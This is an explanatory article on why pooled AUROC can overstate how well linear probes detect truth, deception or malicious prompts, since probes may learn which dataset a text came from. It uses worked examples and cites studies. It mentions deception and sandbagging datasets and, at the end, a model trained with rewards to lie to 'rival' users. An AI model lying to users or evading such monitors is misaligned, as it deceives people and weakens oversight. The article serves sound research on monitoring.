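# Pooled and per-domain evaluation of probes: how a classifier can learn which dataset a text came from instead of whether it is true

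## Probes, AUROC and test sets built from several datasets

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text from the internal state of a language model processing that text. It may predict, for example, whether a statement is true, an answer is deceptive or a user's request is malicious. Researchers often train and test probes on several datasets combined and report a single figure for all of them, commonly the AUROC, which measures how well the probe's scores rank positive examples above negative ones. But the datasets differ in topic, format and share of positive examples, and a classifier that responds to those differences can score well on the combined data even if it separates true from false poorly, or not at all, within any one dataset.

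### From activations to a score

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called an activation vector, which the next layer uses to compute its own. The vector has 4,096 entries in Llama-3.1-8B and 5,120 in Qwen2.5-14B, two open models on which Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests. A single entry seldom means much by itself because it usually helps encode several unrelated concepts.

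A prompt of fifty tokens yields fifty such vectors at every layer, so anyone who trains a probe has to choose which to use. Tsatsos picks one layer and averages the vectors of the last eight tokens. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trains probes to detect malicious prompts and takes the vector at the last token of the user's message, mainly from the model's final layer.

A linear probe multiplies each entry of the vector by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant:

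score = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

Here x is the activation vector, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. Real activation vectors have thousands of entries, but with just two, x = (1.5, −0.5), w = (0.8, 0.4) and b = 0.1 give a score of 1.2 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.1. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far along that direction a text lies. Moving x at right angles to w does not change the score.

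Logistic regression is the usual way to find the weights from labelled examples. It converts the score s into an estimated probability that the example is positive, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so the score of 1.1 above becomes 0.75. It then assigns each training example a penalty, −log p if the example is positive and −log(1 − p) if it is negative. The penalty for a positive example is 0.11 when p = 0.9 and 2.30 when p = 0.1, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily. Fitting means adjusting w and b to minimise the total penalty, called the cross-entropy. This problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck at a minimum that is not the lowest one.

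Researchers commonly rescale each entry of x to a common spread before fitting, so that no entry dominates just because its values are large. They also add a term to the penalty that grows with the size of the weights, which is known as regularisation. Tsatsos has 450 labelled prompts and several thousand weights. With so many more weights than examples, a linear rule can usually fit the training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. Performance on the training examples is therefore very weak evidence that a probe works, and the probe has to be judged on test examples. The fitting procedure uses only the activations and the labels, so any direction that correlates with the labels in the training examples will lower the penalty, whatever it encodes.

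The method began in image recognition. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a linear classifier to each layer of image-recognition networks to measure how easily a linear rule could recover the correct class from that layer. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. Fitting a probe changes only the probe's own weights.

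### AUROC as a count over pairs

Suppose a probe gives three true statements the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false statements the scores 0.6 and 0.2. Pairing each true statement with each false one gives six pairs. The true statement has the higher score in five of them; the exception is the pair with scores 0.4 and 0.6. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83.

The AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn positive example scores above a randomly drawn negative one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking gives 1, random scores give about 0.5, and a value well below 0.5 means negatives tend to score above positives. Many papers call it AUC.

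A probe in use has to produce decisions, and for that it needs a threshold, a value above which the system treats an example as positive. Each threshold has two rates. The true positive rate is the share of positive examples that score above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of negative examples that do. Accuracy, the share of all examples on the correct side, mixes the two. For the five statements above:

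| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 2/3 | 0 | 4/5 |
| 0.5 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 3/5 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1/2 | 4/5 |

Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold draws the receiver operating characteristic curve, and the area under that curve equals the pair count, again 5/6. (Hence the name: area under the receiver operating characteristic.)

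AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If all five scores were half as large, a threshold of 0.5 would reject every statement and accuracy would drop to 2/5, but the AUROC would stay at 0.83. Accuracy also depends heavily on the mix of labels. In BIPIA, one of the sources in Fomin's collection, 95.3% of the prompts are malicious, so a detector that flags every prompt with the same score is 95.3% accurate, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every pair is a tie. This is much of AUROC's appeal when one class is far larger than the other. Making decisions still requires a threshold, though, and those decisions can be poor even when the AUROC is good.

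### Why researchers want probes for truth

Language models produce false statements in the same fluent, confident prose as true ones. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) explored the idea that the model's activations might still differ between the two. They reasoned that a model needs this information to predict what comes next. For example, after "The sun orbits the Earth", a remark that people once believed this becomes more likely. They also explained that a model could write a falsehood and still encode it as false, because it produces one token at a time and cannot take any back. Once it has written "Pluto is the smallest", few true endings are left. A classifier running alongside the model could then flag the sentence for the reader, or have the model delete it and try again.

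To test this, they assembled 6,084 statements on six topics, including cities, companies and chemical elements. For most topics, they wrote a true statement from a row of a table ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1") and made a false one by substituting the value from another row. Their classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, not a linear probe. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, for each topic in turn. With activations from the best layer, accuracy averaged 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA-2-7b, compared with 50% for guessing. LLaMA-2-7b's accuracy was 92% on cities but 69% on chemical elements.

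In the same study, one classifier ranked sentences fairly well but lost accuracy because its threshold was too low. On 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written itself, the classifier for the last layer had an AUROC of 0.76 but an accuracy of only 0.62 at a threshold of 0.5. It labelled about 70% of the sentences true when fewer than half were. Azaria and Mitchell then used 30% of the sentences to choose a new threshold of about 0.87, and accuracy on the remaining sentences rose to 0.71.

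Levinstein and Herrmann (2025), in *Still no lie detector for language models*, tested this method and a second one and concluded that both fail to generalise "in very basic ways". Negation is one example. *Truth is Universal* (2024) reports that Azaria and Mitchell trained only on affirmative statements, and that a classifier trained this way fails on negated ones. The same paper describes the move to linear classifiers. Their success on simple statements suggested that there is a "truth direction", a single line through activation space along which true and false statements separate.

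Researchers also began to look for lies and deception, which differ from falsehood. On one common definition, a model lies only if it outputs something false despite knowing the truth, so a model that gets a date wrong by mistake has not lied. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) expresses the hope for lie detectors that remain reliable in new and complex situations. In practice, the targets are not always clearly separated. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier linear probes for truth, lies and deception and finds that they differ mainly in their training data. Some probes that their developers present as deception detectors are in effect trained to detect lies.

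Probes also add little expense, because they reuse activations that the monitored model has already computed. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that monitoring a model's traffic with a second model of similar size could double the expense. Google has deployed probes of this kind in Gemini, its main language model, to detect attempts at cyberattacks.

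### Collections of datasets

A detector meant for unfamiliar situations needs a varied test, and no single dataset covers the ways a model can say something false, so researchers combine existing datasets. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trains probes on short factual statements and evaluates them on ten deception datasets, in which a model responds to various scenarios. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) also uses ten datasets. Five cover different types of truth, such as definitional, logical and ethical, with about 8,000 samples. Others record how a model behaves in role-play (371 samples), in an insider-trading scenario (1,500) or when sandbagging, that is, deliberately underperforming (1,000). A statement about logic and a transcript of a simulated stock trader can have the same label but differ in almost every other respect.

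A *domain* is a group of examples with a common source. In these collections each domain is a dataset, but examples can also be grouped by topic, task or the model that generated the text. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026), which studies attempts at mathematics problems, each problem is a domain. The *base rate* of a domain is its share of positive examples.

Base rates vary widely because people built the datasets for different purposes. Fomin's collection holds 105,000 prompts from 18 sources. Overall, 47% of the prompts are malicious, but most of the datasets contain only one kind of prompt. After Fomin merges two closely related sources, six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five, including a set of Enron emails, contain only harmless ones. The other six contain both, with malicious shares from 30% to 95.3%.

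A dataset whose examples all carry the same label is a *single-class dataset*. It has no AUROC because it has no pairs of examples with different labels. We can still measure one error rate at a fixed threshold. Kramár and colleagues evaluate their probes this way, reporting the false alarm rate on each harmless test set and the miss rate on each set of attacks.

How the researcher divides the examples between training and testing also affects what a test can show. In *cross-validation*, the researcher splits the data into several parts, or folds, trains on all but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats until every fold has been used for testing. Fomin uses five stratified folds, meaning that each has the same proportion of malicious prompts. No prompt is in training and test at once, but every sizeable source supplies prompts to both. This kind of test is *in-distribution*, meaning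 that it uses new examples from the same sources as the training data.

The choice of folds can change what a result means even when the classifier stays the same. Azaria and Mitchell made each topic a fold, so the classifier was tested on a topic absent from its training data. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses their neural network but draws six folds at random from all topics combined, so the test is in-distribution. Leaving out whole datasets applies Azaria and Mitchell's stricter test to a collection like Fomin's.

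Probes can look close to perfect on in-distribution tests. Fomin's logistic regression on Llama-3.1-8B reaches an AUROC of 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.997 on the separate test sets that six of the sources provide. Both figures are *pooled*, meaning that each is a single AUROC computed over the examples from all the domains in the test. It is based on pairs of one malicious and one harmless prompt, some from the same dataset and others from two different datasets. The proportions depend on which examples the researcher included. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, therefore stress that a ranking of detectors by pooled AUROC describes one particular mix of groups.

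A developer may want to know whether a probe can tell true statements about chemistry from false ones, or an honest trader from a deceptive one. The pooled score covers the whole collection, so the developer also needs to know whether a high score means that the probe detects the property within each dataset.

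## What a pooled AUROC counts

An AUROC over several datasets is still the share of positive-negative pairs that the probe ranks correctly. Some are *within-domain pairs*, with both examples from the same domain, such as a true and a false statement about chemistry. The rest are *cross-domain pairs*, such as a true statement about chemistry and a deceptive message from a simulated trader. To rank within-domain pairs correctly and consistently, a probe has to respond to something that differs between true and false statements of the same origin, but it can rank a cross-domain pair correctly just by scoring one dataset above the other. A pooled AUROC's usefulness as a measure of truth detection therefore depends on how many pairs of each kind the test set contains.

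### Splitting the pairs

Suppose a test set has P positive and N negative examples, which makes P × N pairs of one positive and one negative. A pair counts as 1 if the probe gives the positive example the higher score, 0.5 if the two scores are tied, and 0 if the negative example scores higher. The pooled AUROC is the average of these values over all P × N pairs.

Domain k holds P_k of the positives and N_k of the negatives, so it supplies P_k × N_k within-domain pairs. Let λ be the share of all pairs that are within-domain, with K domains in total:

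λ = (P₁N₁ + P₂N₂ + … + P_K N_K) / (P × N)

Every pair is either within-domain or cross-domain. The within-domain pairs number λPN, so together they earn λPN times their average number of points, which is the within-domain AUROC. The cross-domain pairs earn (1 − λ)PN times their own average. Adding the two and dividing by PN gives

pooled AUROC = λ × within-domain AUROC + (1 − λ) × cross-domain AUROC

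The proof requires no assumptions about the probe or how its scores are distributed, and the identity holds exactly for any test set that has pairs of both kinds. If one kind is missing, its term drops out. λ is also the probability that a positive and a negative example, each drawn at random, come from the same domain.

Sudjianto and Liu (2025) give a toy example with two groups in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*. The first group has positives with scores 0.9 and 0.8 and a negative with 0.4. The second has a positive with 0.6 and negatives with 0.7 and 0.3. Of the nine positive-negative pairs, four are within a group and five cross between groups. The model misranks only one pair, the 0.6 positive and the 0.7 negative in the second group, which puts it at chance within that group. Across both groups, the within-group AUROC is 3/4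 and the cross-group AUROC is 1, so the pooled AUROC is 4/9 × 3/4 + 5/9 × 1 = 8/9, or 0.89.

Kallus and Zhou (2019) proved the same result in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, six years before Sudjianto and Liu, who believed their own decomposition was the first formal one. Kallus and Zhou defined the xAUC of two groups a and b as the probability that a positive example from a scores above a negative example from b. The overall AUROC is a weighted sum of the xAUCs for all ordered pairs of groups, including each group paired with itself. Each pair's weight is the share of all positives that belong to a times the share of all negatives that belong to b. The terms in which a and b are the same group give λ and the within-domain term.

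They were interested in the cross-group terms. Using data from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, they trained a model to rank people who did not reoffend above people who reoffended violently. The AUROC was roughly even within the two groups, at 0.737 among Black people and 0.701 among white people. But a Black person who did not reoffend ranked above a white person who reoffended violently with probability 0.604, while a white person who did not reoffend ranked above a Black person who reoffended violently with probability 0.813. The within-group figures did not show this large disparity. With probes, the concern is usually the reverse, that good cross-domain rankings hide poor within-domain ones.

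Bulut (September 2026) states the identity in the two-term form above. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, derive a similar identity for a verifier that checks one of two requirements for success. They split the failed outputs into those that fail the requirement it checks and those that meet it but fail the other. The verifier's overall AUROC is a weighted average of its AUROCs for the two sets of failures, so a change in the mix can lower it even if the verifier doesn't change.

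### How much each domain weighs

The within-domain AUROC in the identity is an average of the per-domain AUROCs, in which domain k has weight P_k × N_k. For a domain with n examples and base rate π, that product is n²π(1 − π). The weight grows with the square of the dataset's size, so at equal base rates a dataset ten times as large has a hundred times the weight. For a given size, the weight is largest when the two classes are balanced. BIPIA, in which 95.3% of the prompts are malicious, has about 18% of the weight of an equally large dataset that is half malicious, and a dataset with only one class has zero weight.

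Other averages measure slightly different things. For example, *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (Chen, Verma and colleagues, 2026) weights each group by its number of cases. That average is a reasonable summary, but substituting it for the pair-weighted average in the identity will generally not reproduce the pooled AUROC.

### A score that depends only on the dataset

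An *identity-only score* depends only on the example's domain. (Bulut calls it "question-only" because each domain in that work is a problem.) Every example in a domain gets the same score, so every within-domain pair is a tie. Each per-domain AUROC is therefore exactly 0.5, but the pooled AUROC can still be high.

Take two datasets of 1,000 statements each. Dataset A has 900 true statements and 100 false ones, and dataset B has 100 true and 900 false. The probe outputs 1 for anything from A and 0 for anything from B. There are 1,000 true and 1,000 false statements in all, so a million pairs:

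| True statement from | False statement from | Pairs | Result | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 900 × 900 = 810,000 | won | 810,000 |
| A | A | 900 × 100 = 90,000 | tied | 45,000 |
| B | B | 100 × 900 = 90,000 | tied | 45,000 |
| B | A | 100 × 100 = 10,000 | lost | 0 |

The points add up to 900,000, which gives a pooled AUROC of 0.90. In the identity, λ is 0.18 and the cross-domain AUROC is 810,000/820,000, or 0.988. The within-domain AUROC is 0.5 because the probe does not rank any statement above another from the same dataset.

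A probe can also rank statements within each dataset while still scoring every statement from A above every statement from B. The cross-domain pairs still contribute 0.81, and the within-domain pairs contribute 0.18 times their AUROC. A probe that is perfect within both datasets has a pooled AUROC of 0.99. One that gets every within-domain pair backwards, scoring each false statement above each true one from the same dataset, still has 0.81, which would look like a respectable result. The probe's ability to separate true from false statements within a dataset can therefore change the pooled AUROC by at most 0.18.

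Pooled AUROC can also lead to choosing the wrong probe. Suppose a second probe responds to truth, ignores the dataset, and scores the true text above the false one in 85% of pairs, both within and across datasets. Its pooled AUROC is 0.85, so it would rank below the identity-only score of 0.90 on a leaderboard.

### Changing the base rates

The 0.90 comes entirely from the difference in base rates. Keep two datasets of equal size and the same identity-only score, but vary the shares of true statements:

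| True in A | True in B | λ | Cross-domain AUROC | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In these mirror-image cases the pooled AUROC equals the base rate of A, so even a moderate imbalance of 70% to 30% gives 0.70. λ falls as the imbalance grows, so there are fewer pairs that could show the probe is relying on dataset identity, while dataset identity becomes more useful.

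With more than two domains, scoring domain i above domain j orders P_i × N_j true-false pairs correctly and P_j × N_i incorrectly. The first number is larger exactly when i has the higher base rate, so the best identity-only score ranks the domains by base rate. If all base rates are equal, the two numbers are equal for every pair of domains, and an identity-only score gets exactly 0.5 however it orders them. For example, two datasets that are both 90% true give 0.5, whatever their sizes. Even with equal base rates, the pooled AUROC does not measure within-domain performance. If a probe separates true from false well inside each dataset but scores one whole dataset higher than the other, the cross-domain pairs can lower the pooled AUROC.

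In the last row of the table, both datasets are single-class, so there are no within-domain pairs and λ is 0. The identity-only score and a perfect truth detector would both get an AUROC of 1.0. No metric could distinguish them on this test set, because one dataset contains only true statements and the other only false ones. Collections in use often include single-class datasets. Most of the datasets in Fomin's collection are single-class, and every pair that includes a prompt from one of these is a cross-domain pair.

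### Many small domains

With K domains of equal size and equal base rates, λ is 1/K. Ten such datasets give λ = 0.1, and each one supplies a hundredth of all pairs. If the base rates differ while the sizes stay equal, λ is smaller still. (One very large mixed dataset can raise it, because its weight grows with the square of its size.)

The extreme case, λ = 0, is common in research on reasoning. If each problem is a domain and the model attempts each problem once, no domain has both a correct and an incorrect attempt. Bulut points out that even a perfect pooled AUROC then cannot show that a probe has learned anything about the attempt beyond the difficulty of the problem. The published result closest to those Bulut examines came from a study with this design.

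A near-perfect pooled AUROC limits how badly a probe can do within a domain. Fomin's cross-validated figure of 0.996, for example, means that the probe misranks 0.4% of all pairs, counting a tie as half an error. Suppose 5% of all pairs fall within one domain. Even if every misranked pair were among them, the probe would misrank at most 8% of that domain's pairs, so its AUROC there would be at least 0.92. The pooled figure is therefore evidence that the probe works within a domain of that size.

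But few domains are that large. Fomin's 105,000 prompts make about 2.7 billion pairs, and a half-malicious dataset would need more than 23,000 prompts to supply 5% of them. One with 1,000 prompts supplies 250,000 pairs, or about 0.009%. If a probe ranked every pair within that dataset backwards, the pooled AUROC would fall by less than 0.0001, which is too small to show at the three decimals that papers usually report.

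### How far this is Simpson's paradox

The 0.90 example resembles Simpson's paradox up to a point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* illustrates the best-known version with a medical example in which treated patients do better than untreated patients among men and among women, but not in the population as a whole. Many authors use the term more broadly. Weinberger, in *Simpson’s Paradox and Tests of Racial Discrimination*, applies it to any association that "reverses, emerges, or disappears" when a population is divided into subpopulations.

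In the form of Simpson's paradox relevant here, an association appears in the aggregate but not in the subgroups. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (Yang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) lists this as Yule's association paradox. Karl Pearson found an early case in skull measurements. According to the wiki page *Simpson paradox*, the correlation between length and breadth was 0.087 among males and −0.042 among females, but 0.197 with both sexes together.

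A small change turns the 0.90 example into a textbook instance. In the original, the score never varies within a dataset, so it cannot be associated with anything there. Suppose the probe instead outputs 1 for a random 90% of the statements in A and a random 10% of those in B, regardless of truth, and that the share of true statements in each output group exactly matches its expected value. Then 90% of the statements in A and 10% of those in B are true, whether the probe outputs 1 or 0. In the pooled data, 82% of the statements with output 1 are true, compared with 18% of those with output 0. The pooled AUROC is 0.82, and each per-domain AUROC is 0.5.

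The same thing happens in other fields. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) uses a square map with more points in one half than in the other, spread evenly within each half. A location's horizontal coordinate predicts the presence of points with an AUROC of about 0.7 over the whole map and about 0.5 within either half.

In both problems, an aggregate figure reflects differences between groups, and a reader may mistake it for a relationship within them. The arithmetic differs, because the recovery rate of treated patients is a weighted average of the rates for treated men and treated women. The paradox arises because the treated and the untreated include men and women in different proportions. A pooled AUROC is an average over pairs, and some of those pairs are cross-domain and belong to no single domain. In the example, both per-domain AUROCs are 0.5,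 so no weighting of them can produce the pooled value of 0.90.

This matters when comparing two probes. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021) connects the surprise of Simpson's paradox to the "sure-thing principle", by which a method that helps in every case must also help on average, whatever the mix of cases. The principle holds for accuracy, so a probe that is more accurate than another on every dataset is also more accurate on the pooled test set. But a probe with a higher AUROC on every dataset can still have a lower pooled AUROC, because pooling adds cross-domain pairs. Movahhedrad and colleagues document reversals of this kind.

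Accuracy is not a safer measure than AUROC. A classifier that labels everything from A true and everything from B false is 90% accurate on the pooled data and on each dataset. Per-dataset accuracy reveals the problem only if the reader knows the base rates and compares each figure with the accuracy of always guessing the more common label. The Brier score, the mean squared error of predicted probabilities, has the same limitation. Sudjianto and Liu recommend it alongside AUROC because, unlike AUROC, its pooled value is a weighted average of the group values. Predicting 0.9 for everything in A and 0.1 for everything in B gives a Brier score of 0.09 on each dataset, compared with 0.25 for always predicting 0.5 (lower is better). But the per-domain AUROC of the same predictions is 0.5 on both.

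A pooled AUROC can mislead without the reversal or disappearance within domains that the term "Simpson's paradox" suggests. A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 pooled and 0.65 within each domain separates true from false statements better than chance in every dataset, but far less well than the pooled figure implies.

A gap between pooled and per-domain AUROC also doesn't prove that a probe relies on dataset identity. In the same paper on spatial data, distance to the nearest geological fault predicts the location of gold deposits with an AUROC of 0.89 across a survey region of 330 by 400 km, but only 0.79 within 20 km of a fault and 0.66 within 5 km. Distance to a fault is a sensible predictor of gold, but it varies less inside the narrower zones, so the sites there are harder to tell apart. Per-domain AUROC can be low for a similar reason if, for example, a dataset contains only borderline prompts.

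The gap between pooled and within-domain AUROC can also be small. Chen and colleagues predicted patients' sex, age group and self-reported race from images of tissue, and suspected that differences in diagnosis explained some of their success. Scoring the predictions within groups of similar diagnoses lowered the AUROC only modestly. Checking whether the pooled figure is misleading for a given collection requires the within-domain figures.

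### Why a larger test set does not help

Collecting more data would not change the result in the 0.90 example. If every count were 100 times larger, there would be 10 billion pairs, with 8.1 billion won, 1.8 billion tied and 100 million lost. The pooled AUROC would still be 0.90, λ would still be 0.18, and the probe still could not separate true from false in either dataset.

The confidence interval does narrow as the sample grows. If the true and false statements are treated as random draws from the pool, the 95% interval runs from about 0.887 to 0.913 for the original 2,000 statements and from 0.899 to 0.901 for 200,000. Both intervals correctly describe how much the pooled AUROC might vary if someone drew a new sample from the same mixture of datasets. But the pooled AUROC is a weighted sum of the within-domain and cross-domain AUROCs. Many combinations of the two give the same sum, and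 estimating it more precisely with a larger sample from the same mixture leaves all of them possible.

Adding datasets can make this problem worse. If the new datasets are similar in size to the old ones and have equally varied base rates, λ shrinks, so within-domain pairs count for even less in the pooled AUROC.

Changing the composition does help, even if it means discarding data. If we keep only 100 true and 100 false statements from each of A and B, the test set shrinks to a fifth of its original size, but both base rates become 50% and the identity-only score drops from 0.90 to 0.50. Single-class datasets can't be balanced this way, since no selection of Enron emails will contain a malicious prompt.

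## How dataset identity can stand in for the label

When datasets have different proportions of true statements, ordinary training pushes a probe towards scoring each statement by the dataset it came from. Logistic regression fits the weights to give the most accurate probabilities across the whole training set. If 90% of the statements in a dataset are true, a statement's membership in that dataset is good evidence that it is true, so weights that detect the dataset can make the probabilities more accurate.

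### Base rates in the log-odds

The score in logistic regression is an estimate of the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the example is positive. Bayes' theorem gives the best possible value. For an activation vector x from domain k with base rate π_k, it is

log-odds = ln[ P(x | true, k) / P(x | false, k) ] + ln[ π_k / (1 − π_k) ]

The first term is the evidence within the domain. It is positive if activations like x are more common among the domain's true statements than among its false ones. The second term is the log-odds of the base rate, which is the same for every example in the domain.

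In the 0.90 example, the second term is ln 9, or about 2.2, for dataset A and about −2.2 for dataset B. This gives a statement from A an advantage of 2 ln 9, or about 4.4, over a statement from B. To offset that advantage, the statement from B needs a likelihood ratio (the fraction inside the first logarithm) 81 times as large.

Weak evidence of truth cannot make up that difference. Suppose the activations contain one useful measurement, normally distributed within each dataset, and that it averages half a standard deviation higher for true statements than for false ones. It then ranks 64% of within-domain pairs correctly, and the first term rarely goes beyond 1.1 in either direction. We can calculate how different scores would do on the two datasets:

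| What the score uses | Average penalty | Pooled AUROC | Within-domain AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (always 50%) | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Evidence of truth only | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Dataset only | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.64 |

Training a probe minimises cross-entropy. Evidence of truth lowers it by 0.03, while recognising the dataset lowers it by 0.37. Once a probe uses the dataset, evidence of truth lowers cross-entropy by only about 0.01 more, so training does little to make the probe use that evidence.

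A linear probe can easily add the second term. If the two datasets differ along some direction in activation space, a weight along that direction raises one dataset's scores relative to the other's. Regularisation probably makes this more likely, because the probe needs only a small weight to use a large difference in the activations. Differences in topic and format between datasets may well be larger than the difference between a true and a false sentence on the same topic.

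A probe that uses dataset identity is doing what the pooled objective rewards. Ranking examples by their true probability of being positive gives the highest possible AUROC, and that probability depends on each dataset's base rate. The probe fails only as a truth detector, or when the base rates change. If the share of true statements in A fell to 50%, the probe would still add 2.2 to every score there, and it would give a typical false statement from A an 89% chance of being true.

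When all domains have the same base rate, the second term is the same for every example, so it gives the probe no reason to learn the source. Otherwise, any feature that identifies the source can help the probe predict the label.

### Naming the dataset

Computer vision researchers have long known that classifiers can do this. *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) introduced a game called Name That Dataset, in which a classifier predicts which of twelve collections an image came from. The collections include ImageNet, Caltech 101 and a set of cars. Classifiers did well at the game, and a model that performed well on one dataset tended to perform poorly on the others.

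Later image collections were far larger and more varied, but a network could still tell them apart. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, trained a network on a million images from each of three collections, YFCC, CC and DataComp. It identified the source of new images 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty volunteers with machine learning backgrounds averaged 45.4%, even though they could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked.

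One of their experiments closely resembles probing. They took a network that had learned from ImageNet without labels, froze it, and trained only a linear classifier on its features. The classifier identified which of the three collections an image came from with 76.2% accuracy, although the network itself had not been trained on any of them. A representation can therefore make the source easy to read without being trained to do so.

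Liu and He also checked whether the classifier was memorising images. They drew three fake datasets at random from YFCC alone. A network could perfectly memorise which set each training image came from, with up to 10,000 images per set, but its accuracy on new images stayed at about 33%, which is chance. The real datasets must therefore differ in ways that carry over to new images. Accuracy on the real datasets was still 68.4% after they shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels, so compression artefacts are not the main explanation.

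Some of the differences come from how people gathered the images. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) finds that YFCC, which comes entirely from the photo-sharing site Flickr, has many outdoor scenes and human interactions. DataComp has the fewest distinct objects per image, possibly because its creators selected images that resemble those in ImageNet. These differences matter mainly when a label is more common in one dataset than in another.

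### Pneumonia and the hospital

One such label comes from medical imaging. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The gap in log-odds is about 3.75, close to the 4.4 in the example above.

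A network they trained on both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the two hospitals combined, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. Networks trained on only one hospital did about as well on that hospital's X-rays, with 0.802 for Mount Sinai and 0.750 for the NIH. Training on both therefore raised the pooled AUROC without clearly improving the detection of pneumonia at either hospital. About a quarter of the pairs in the combined test are within-hospital, so the formula from the previous section gives a cross-hospital AUROC of about 0.98.

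Zech and colleagues then scored every X-ray by its hospital's pneumonia rate, ignoring the image, and got an AUC of 0.861. They also trained a network to identify the hospital, and it was right for at least 99.95% of the X-rays from each of the two hospitals. One clue was a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the field of view, but the network didn't depend on it. On average, 73% of the regions in an NIH image were each enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

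These results show that the hospital was both recognisable and useful. To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the networks to rely on it, they built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every set had the same overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but a different split between the hospitals. They trained a network on each set and tested it on new X-rays from the same two hospitals and on X-rays from a third source, Indiana University. The hospital-only column is calculated from the pneumonia rates:

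| Mount Sinai rate | NIH rate | Hospital-only AUROC | AUROC, same hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

With equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the original hospitals. Unequal rates raised the score at the original hospitals, in line with the log-odds argument, but none of that gain carried over to Indiana. It is less clear whether performance in Indiana fell, because the data there contained only 39 cases of pneumonia and each AUROC could easily be off by about 0.08.

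### Two labels that never disagree

In the 0.90 example, 200 of the 2,000 statements have the opposite of their dataset's usual label. A probe that tracks only the source misclassifies these statements, so training somewhat favors a probe that tracks truth. Without them, the training data would not distinguish a truth probe from a source probe.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, uses the term *perfect aliasing* for the case where two labels agree on every training example. A probe fitted to one label then has the same weights as a probe fitted to the other, because the training examples and label values are identical. Calling it a truth probe is an interpretation that the training data cannot support or refute.

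Jayabahu's demonstration is a game about a secret bit. The system prompt states whether the bit is 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The language model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters. Which letter stands for which value changes on every trial, so a probe can't rely on the letter alone.

The true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same in trials with an ally and always opposite in trials with a rival. When a probe fitted only on ally trials is tested on rival trials, its AUROC for the true bit and its AUROC for the prescribed answer therefore add up to 1.

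Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied in every rival trial, then fitted probes to its final layer. Across three training runs, probes fitted on ally trials averaged an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on held-out rival trials. They ranked nearly every pair backwards, so they predicted the prescribed answer almost perfectly. Probes fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000.

The score of 1.000 means that a linear probe could still recover the bit. In that sense, the model had not hidden or discarded the truth, although someone who had seen only the 0.006 might have concluded that it had. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels, because the second set of probes also had about twice as many training examples, including rival trials with correct labels. The prompt also states the bit, so these probes may be reading a retained copy of it,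 which is easier than judging whether a statement is true.

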